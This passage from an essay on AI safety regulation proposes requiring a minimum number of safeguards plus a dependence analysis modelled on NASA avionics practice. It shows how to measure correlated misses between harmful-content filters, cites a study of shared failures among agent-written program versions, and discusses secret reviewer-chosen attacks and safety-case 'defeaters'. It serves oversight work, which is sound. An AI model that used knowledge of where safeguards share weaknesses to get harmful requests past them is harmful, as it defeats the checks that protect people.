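Combining a minimum with a dependence analysis is closest to what NASA does. The analysis could follow NASA's guide to failure-tolerant avionics, which lists the evidence reviewers need. Designers have to analyze how each function can fail, define the regions that a fault should not spread beyond, and state a "failure hypothesis", meaning the failures the design is meant to withstand. An AI developer could similarly list the ways each safeguard can fail, map the models, servers, passwords and staff that safeguards share, and state what kind of attacker it has planned for.

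The developer could also measure shared failures directly, which is easier for AI than for spacecraft because a company can run thousands of tests cheaply. If two filters each miss 5 percent of 10,000 harmful test requests, about 25 requests should get past both when the filters fail independently. About 39 should get past both if the filters share 3 percent of their misses. If they share 30 percent, the number should be about 162, which a reviewer could easily distinguish from 25.

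*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 48 versions of a program, all written by AI agents. The researchers ran the versions on a million inputs and compared the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed with the number expected if failures were independent. They found that the failures were not independent, although 27 of the 48 versions never failed.

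Such a test covers only the kinds of input it includes. Reviewers would therefore need to choose some of the attacks themselves, keep them secret from the developer, and repeat the test when the developer changes a model or filter.

A full safety case can cover much more, including whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it is the hardest to check. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in such arguments. In their preferred method, anyone who doubts a step records the doubt as a "defeater", and the developer must refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. This would make a weak argument harder to hide, provided people outside the company could add their own doubts.

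For most AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, requiring a minimum number of safeguards along with a dependence analysis looks like the best starting point. This approach relies mainly on facts that a developer already has or can measure, and it gives developers less reason to add copies of the same safeguard than a fixed count does. But it cannot show that the remaining risk is low enough, so the most dangerous models would also need a safety case.
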